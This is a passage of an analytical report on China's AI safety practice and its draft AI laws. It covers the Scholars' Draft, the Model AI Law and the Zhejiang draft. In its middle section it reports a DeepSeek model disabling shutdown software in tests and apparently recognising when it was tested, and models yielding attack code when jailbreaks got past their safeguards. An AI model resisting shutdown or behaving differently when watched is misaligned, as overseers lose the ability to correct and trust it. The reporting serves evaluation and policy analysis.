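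Presidents Xi and Trump took up part of this agenda. In Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while the Chinese announcement gave no details. In September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow anything down.

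The incident channel resembles what Xiao proposed in May, but it is an obvious idea for two nuclear powers, so the resemblance is weak evidence that CISS influenced the result. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and Bessent said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of that meeting was short and added little detail. So far the governments have agreed to talk and to tell each other about accidents, but not on what developers must do to prevent them.

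### What Concordia AI's reports measure

Readers checking the experts' claims against China's record will probably start with Concordia AI's overviews of AI safety in China, published since October 2023 and most recently in July 2026. The reports describe what Chinese institutions do and devote little space to arguing that China should lead. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), for example, covers technical research, foreign and domestic governance, company practices, expert views and public opinion. It leaves out autonomous weapons and the security of AI systems against theft or attack.

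The best-known figure in the 2024 edition is Concordia's count of papers and preprints on frontier AI safety to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. Concordia found nearly 15 a month over the six months to spring 2024, up from an average of six a month over the previous seven months. The most common topic was alignment, meaning attempts to make AI systems behave as people intend. Research on how frontier models work internally was relatively scarce.

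The increase is real but hard to interpret. Concordia counted only papers about frontier models, mostly large ones, so a researcher who moved the same kind of work from a small model to a large one would raise the count. The total number of AI papers was probably growing as well, and the count doesn't show whether safety's share grew.

To gauge quality, Concordia identified 11 research groups whose senior researchers had each guided at least three of these papers. Eight of the groups had at least one such researcher with a major research honour. Concordia calls these measures incomplete and lagging. Most of the groups were in universities, and one belonged to Microsoft Research Asia, so the count is very weak evidence of whether companies such as DeepSeek or Alibaba use the research when they build their models.

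Concordia's own tests address that question more directly. It runs a platform that monitors risks in frontier models, and in May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change in measurement may explain part of the rise. Even so, these findings weaken the case for treating the number of papers as a sign of safer products.

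### What developers test and what they publish

To its credit, CAICT has publicly reported serious problems in Chinese models. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". In tests of turning written requests into code, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. When the testers used more advanced tricks to get round the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time.

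CAICT anonymises most of these results, so a hospital or foreign ministry choosing a model often couldn't tell which one failed. Companies also register for the tests voluntarily, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes, and receive certificates afterwards. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan explains that China doesn't require frontier models to undergo regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Zhang says the rules rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt reporting to the government.

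Some of what CAICT tests for is political. In its 2025 report, CAICT acknowledges that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6 per cent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model involved "sensitive categories", and called this a new content security risk. These categories may include things that any regulator would worry about, but in China they would almost certainly include political subjects too. Avoiding those subjects does not make a model less likely to escape human control.

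Companies publish much less than CAICT does. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main results:

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result that matched the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
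| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine releases in the second row are among the 31 in the first. Companies may have tested many of the other models privately. The 857 releases over almost six years must include many minor variants, so the developers would probably look better in a count of only their most important models. Without a similar count for the United States, the figures cannot show that Chinese companies are more secretive than American ones.

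They still weaken the Chinese case for leadership on safety. The government's 2025 Action Plan proposes that countries recognise one another's safety assessments, but a foreign regulator can't recognise an assessment it has never seen. Governments could exchange results in confidence, but most developing countries would have little means of checking them.

There are signs of change. In autumn 2026 AI Safety in China reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model. In October Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua, published independent tests of a recent DeepSeek model. The model was safer than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek and used only public access.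 Fangcun warned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

Disabling a shutdown program in a test falls far short of escaping human control, but it happened less than a year after CAICT rated loss of control as unlikely in the near term. It makes Xue's view that the risk has begun to emerge seem more plausible than CAICT's.

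These findings support both hopeful and sceptical readings of China's sincerity. Party outlets as well as scientists now warn domestic readers of catastrophe, but the warnings have produced few published tests, and official "safety" also covers protecting the regime. The experts' concern seems genuine, and official acceptance of it has clearly grown, though outsiders can still verify little about what companies do before they release a model.

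### The argument over slowing down

The gap between worry and policy is clearest on the pace of development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to an NBC News report that Lee cites. It did so in the same month that the regulators warned about loss of control. The two positions are compatible, since a government can accept that a risk exists and still suspect a rival's motives for proposing a particular remedy, and an agreed pause might well suit whoever was ahead when it began.

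Several prominent Chinese experts agree with the ministry. At a forum Tsinghua co-hosted in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design limits or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, where companies must meet strict safety rules but remain free to innovate. He thought evidence and market forces, not a few company heads, should set the pace. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) recounts the debate. Xinhua's report, *Experts Gather in Hong Kong to Discuss Global AI Governance* (Xie, 2026), covers the forum's opening speeches but omits this argument.

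Gao's exception covers the self-improving systems that Xue wants to avoid, so it is larger than it sounds. To apply it, someone would have to recognise such a system before it became dangerous. Xue, who chaired the discussion, warned that even the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when one would exceed the limits they had set. If he is right, the targeted restrictions Gao prefers would need much better testing than China, or anyone else, has shown so far. The aviation comparison has the same problem. Regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, but only nine of the 857 Chinese releases had a published safety result by launch.

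## What do the scholars' draft AI laws propose, and how do they bear on China's role abroad?

When China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, it also passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. China still has no comprehensive national AI law, as Caixin noted, though an official of the state planning agency promised three days before the vote to speed up work on one. The government hasn't published an official draft either, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The publicly available proposals are nonbinding drafts by academics.

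In 2023 and 2024 the State Council listed a draft AI law among the bills it planned to send to the legislature, according to *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* by Wang, Zhu and colleagues. Its 2025 plan mentioned only legislation for AI's "healthy development", which many observers took as a pause, according to *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025). In May 2026 the State Council again promised a comprehensive law. The legislature's own plan was vaguer. It grouped AI with projects for departments to study and draft, and left any review to depend on circumstances, Legal Daily reported.

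The legislature passed the corruption law about ten weeks after its first reading, which Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) dates to 25 August, so slow procedure doesn't explain the delay to the AI law. AI is a harder subject, but the lack of even an official draft suggests that the government hasn't decided what the law should contain. Scholars usually write two or three drafts before China passes an important law, according to Global Times, so the eventual AI law may well borrow from the scholars' drafts.

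### What the Scholars' Draft contains

The best-known proposal is the Scholars' Draft of March 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Six of its seven drafters work at universities, and the seventh, Cheng Ying, at CAICT. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the draft's 96 articles into English.

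Article 2 covers AI activity in mainland China and activity elsewhere that may affect China's national security, its public interests or the rights of people and organisations in China. A developer in Nairobi could fall under the law if its product affected users in Shanghai, though China would find the law hard to enforce abroad.

Most duties fall on developers, who build AI products, and providers, who offer them to others. Before offering a product, they must assess its security risks, including possible bias, and keep the report for at least three years (Article 42). They may do the assessment themselves. They must also report major incidents (Article 43). Providers must prevent illegal content (Article 47) and put hidden labels on AI output, adding visible labels where the public might be misled (Article 48). Because other Chinese laws define what content is illegal, Article 47 would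 bring existing censorship into the AI law.

Users have fewer duties. They may not remove the labels, and they must pay for damage they cause through their own fault (Article 86). Anyone significantly affected by an AI product can demand an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone and ask for a new one with human involvement (Article 35).

Heavier duties apply to "critical AI". Under Article 50, this includes AI in critical information infrastructure, AI that significantly affects a person's life, freedom or dignity, and the largest foundation models (general models on which others build products). The drafters leave the size thresholds open. Developers and providers of critical AI need a security unit and a named person in charge (Article 52), a risk assessment at least once a year (Article 54) and an emergency plan (Article 56). Regulators would randomly inspect and test critical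 AI (Article 62). Such testing would be a change, since China does not now require regular red-teaming of frontier models.

One short article, Article 77, covers general-purpose AI. It requires developers to make such AI safe through "value alignment and other technical means", assess it regularly and send the results to regulators. Article 94 defines general-purpose AI as having broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields, which arguably describes an ordinary chatbot. Article 77 doesn't require approval before release or specifically address AI that improves itself, the danger Xue Lan most wants to avoid.

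Article 24 lets developers train models on other people's copyrighted works without permission or payment if the use differs from the work's original purpose, doesn't interfere with its normal use and doesn't unreasonably harm the owner. Developers must still mark the source conspicuously, which would be hard to do usefully for a model trained on billions of web pages.

Liability also depends on the type of AI. A provider of ordinary AI pays for harm if it failed in its legal duties, while a provider of critical AI pays unless it can prove that it was not at fault (Article 85). The stricter rule helps victims who cannot examine how the system works. For serious violations, regulators could fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or five per cent of the previous year's turnover (Article 82). They could reduce or waive penalties if the company has a working compliance system,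 cooperates and corrects its mistakes (Article 93).

The chapter on international cooperation commits China to taking part in international rule-making (Article 78) and to foreign aid that narrows the intelligence divide, the gap between countries in computing power, data and AI skills (Article 80). It also gives China the right to take countermeasures against any country that discriminates against Chinese AI (Article 79), a provision that would presumably cover American chip controls. Article 64, in a different chapter, may be the most useful provision for other governments. It promotes mutual recognition of safety assessments, which the Chinese government proposed internationally a year later.

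### The Model AI Law and later drafts

A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first version of its Model AI Law in August 2023. Concordia AI organised DigiChina's English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The team has since revised the law twice. Zhou, Cao and colleagues published the latest version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, in several languages in June 2025, so they evidently wanted foreign readers.

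The Model AI Law centres on a negative list of activities for which companies would need a permit. They would only have to register other activities. A national AI office would run the system, whereas the Scholars' Draft leaves supervision to existing departments under a coordinating mechanism (Articles 58 and 59). Version 3.0 of the Model AI Law adds protection for whistleblowers, support for small companies and a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI. Wang and colleagues call the Model AI Law centralised and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft more flexible. One of those colleagues, Zhu Yue of Tongji University, also co-wrote version 3.0.

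Scholars at Nanjing University have proposed a much shorter "basic law". A short law is easier to agree on but leaves more of the hard choices to regulators.

Zhejiang University took the opposite approach in a draft presented on 24 September 2026. Its team visited more than 20 companies while writing the draft and cut it from 174 articles to 99. Sun Xiaoxia, who presented it, told Red Star News that AI's danger lies less in its power than in a mismatch between a system's abilities, the reliability of its judgement and the task people give it. The drafters grade a system's ability to act and its reliability on four levels each, and the task's impact on three. For example, an AI might read routine medical scans well but be a poor choice for rare diseases. The owner of a weak system could move it to easier work instead of scrapping it.

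This is more precise than a list of risky industries, and the grades would change as the system changed. But the 48 possible combinations make it complicated. Sun acknowledges that the team has yet to work out how to test reliability, how large a gap counts as a mismatch and how the grades would affect liability in court. Until someone answers those questions, two inspectors could easily grade the same system differently.

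### One open model under two drafts

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a very large model and wants to release its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it for free.

Under the Scholars' Draft, the model's size would normally make it critical AI, which requires registration, yearly assessments and an emergency plan. But Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" from the law entirely. If the release qualifies, the company has none of these duties and doesn't have to send regulators safety results for general-purpose AI. Under Article 90, if a criminal later builds a harmful product on the model, the criminal is liable, but the company doesn't share that liability even if it knew about the misuse and did nothing.

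The release might not qualify, however, because the drafters don't define "open-source" and many companies publish a model's weights without its training data or code. The exemption in Article 90 would also be unnecessary if Article 95 already covered every open model. The drafters may have meant the Article 90 exemption for open models that companies charge for, or they may have overlooked the overlap.

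Under the Model AI Law, the company would first check the negative list. If the list covered its model, it would need a permit before release; otherwise, it would register. Version 3.0 includes open-source incentives and the safe harbour, but these probably wouldn't replace a permit.

Because an open release is irreversible, the timing of the check matters more than the number of duties. Only the Model AI Law's permit could keep a dangerous model from spreading. It could also delay many harmless models, and both effects would depend on how officials wrote the list. The Scholars' Draft would give countries that rely on Chinese open models a steady supply with little checking. The Model AI Law could add a check by a Chinese regulator, but importing countries would have to trust that the check was done well.

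Current practice is closer to the Scholars' Draft. A developer that only posts a model on a platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face doesn't have to file it with regulators, according to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025).

### Could other countries use them?

Zhang Linghan told Global Times in March 2024 that the Scholars' Draft shows China's approach to AI governance at the international level. Cheng Ying presented it as an alternative to the EU's AI Act, which Cheng considered too strict and too far from industrial practice. Cheng also accused the EU of setting rules unilaterally to gain bargaining power over other countries. This criticism is in some tension with Article 2 of the Scholars' Draft, which would apply Chinese law to foreign developers in much the same way.

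Zhu Yue has made a bolder claim, calling China's framework for regulating AI a "ready-made blueprint" for global governance. In an article in *Science* in October 2025, Zhu and co-authors described the framework as a system with six pillars. In Xinhua's account, these are exemptions for open-source models, exemptions for research, specialised Internet Courts, stricter governance of AI in scientific work, compulsory ethics review for some high-risk activities, and the gradual release of products from closed tests to real use.

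Most of these features are already in practice, so Zhu's claim is mainly about China's existing rules and lends little support to the unenacted drafts. The co-authors also concluded that the system had kept safety risks under control, which is hard for outsiders to confirm because Chinese developers publish few safety results.

Neither report names a foreign government that has drawn on the Chinese drafts. Zhang and Zhu described what China could offer, which doesn't show that anyone has accepted it. A foreign bill with recognisably similar clauses would be better evidence, as would a ministry citing one of the Chinese drafts when explaining its own.

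A text can serve as a model without being law anywhere. Dozens of countries have based their arbitration laws on a model law from the UN's trade law commission. But many governments helped negotiate that text, whereas Chinese scholars wrote their drafts for China. Another country could adapt the copyright rule in Article 24 or the Zhejiang grading scheme fairly easily, but it would have to replace the content rules. A small state would also gain little from a right to retaliate against large ones.

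The main weakness of an unenacted law as a model is that nobody knows how it would work in practice. A ministry in Kenya or Indonesia would want to know how many inspectors critical AI requires, how long permits take and how judges read the liability rules. China can't yet answer such questions for any of the drafts, though it can for some of its existing rules. Companies had registered more than 2,500 algorithms by August 2024, according to Wang and colleagues, and China's experience of running that registry is probably more useful to another regulator than a well-written draft.

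### One law or many separate rules?

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the academy that led work on the Model AI Law, prefers to start with separate rules. He told Legal Daily in July 2026 that AI's uses differ too much between industries for one law to cover them precisely, and that a comprehensive law written too soon could end up as vague principles. Under his approach, lawmakers would first learn what works from court cases, local laws and pilot schemes.

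Separate rules have been faster to produce than a single AI law. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) describes how regulators drafted, heavily revised and brought into force rules on generative AI within a few months of ChatGPT's appearance. In April 2026 ten agencies issued trial measures on AI ethics review, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. In August the legislature reviewed revisions to the road traffic law that include a chapter on autonomous vehicles.

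The EU's experience is also a reason for caution. Yao Xu of Fudan University points out that in 2025, the year after adopting its AI Act, the EU proposed to relax restrictions on training data. Another reason for delay is that strict laws are unpopular with industry. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a lawyer who has represented Alibaba says that some influential Chinese technology companies have successfully lobbied to change draft policies.

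One argument for a comprehensive law is that ministry rules have limits. The lawyer Zeng Lin told Procuratorate Daily that China's copyright law has no specific provision on AI training. The 2023 rules require companies to respect intellectual property, but they rank below national laws. A court can use them to judge whether a company took proper care, but not as the direct basis for deciding whether it infringed copyright. Companies also complain that separate rules lead to repeated compliance checks and too many procedures before launch. Scholars told Caixin that the Zhejiang drafters had tried to address both problems.

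Local experiments can't fill all these gaps. In August 2026 Hangzhou published a draft regulation with a chapter on open source, graded safety assessments for open-source technology and a more flexible approach to copyrighted training data, Hangzhou Net reported. The state magazine Outlook describes such local laws as preparing the way for national ones. Hangzhou can test the safety assessments, but it can't change national copyright law.

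A comprehensive law would probably also help China's case abroad. Dai Xin, vice dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that a complete and workable legal framework is an important basis for China's international credibility on AI. Foreign governments would find one law easier to study than a collection of ministry rules and could see more clearly which agency was responsible. Dai would limit the law to a framework that sets out the values at stake and who decides what.

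Dai's proposal is compatible with Zhi's, since ministries could keep updating technical rules under such a law. In November, the planning agency's official promised much the same combination, a comprehensive law with faster separate rules under it for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. He gave no date for either.
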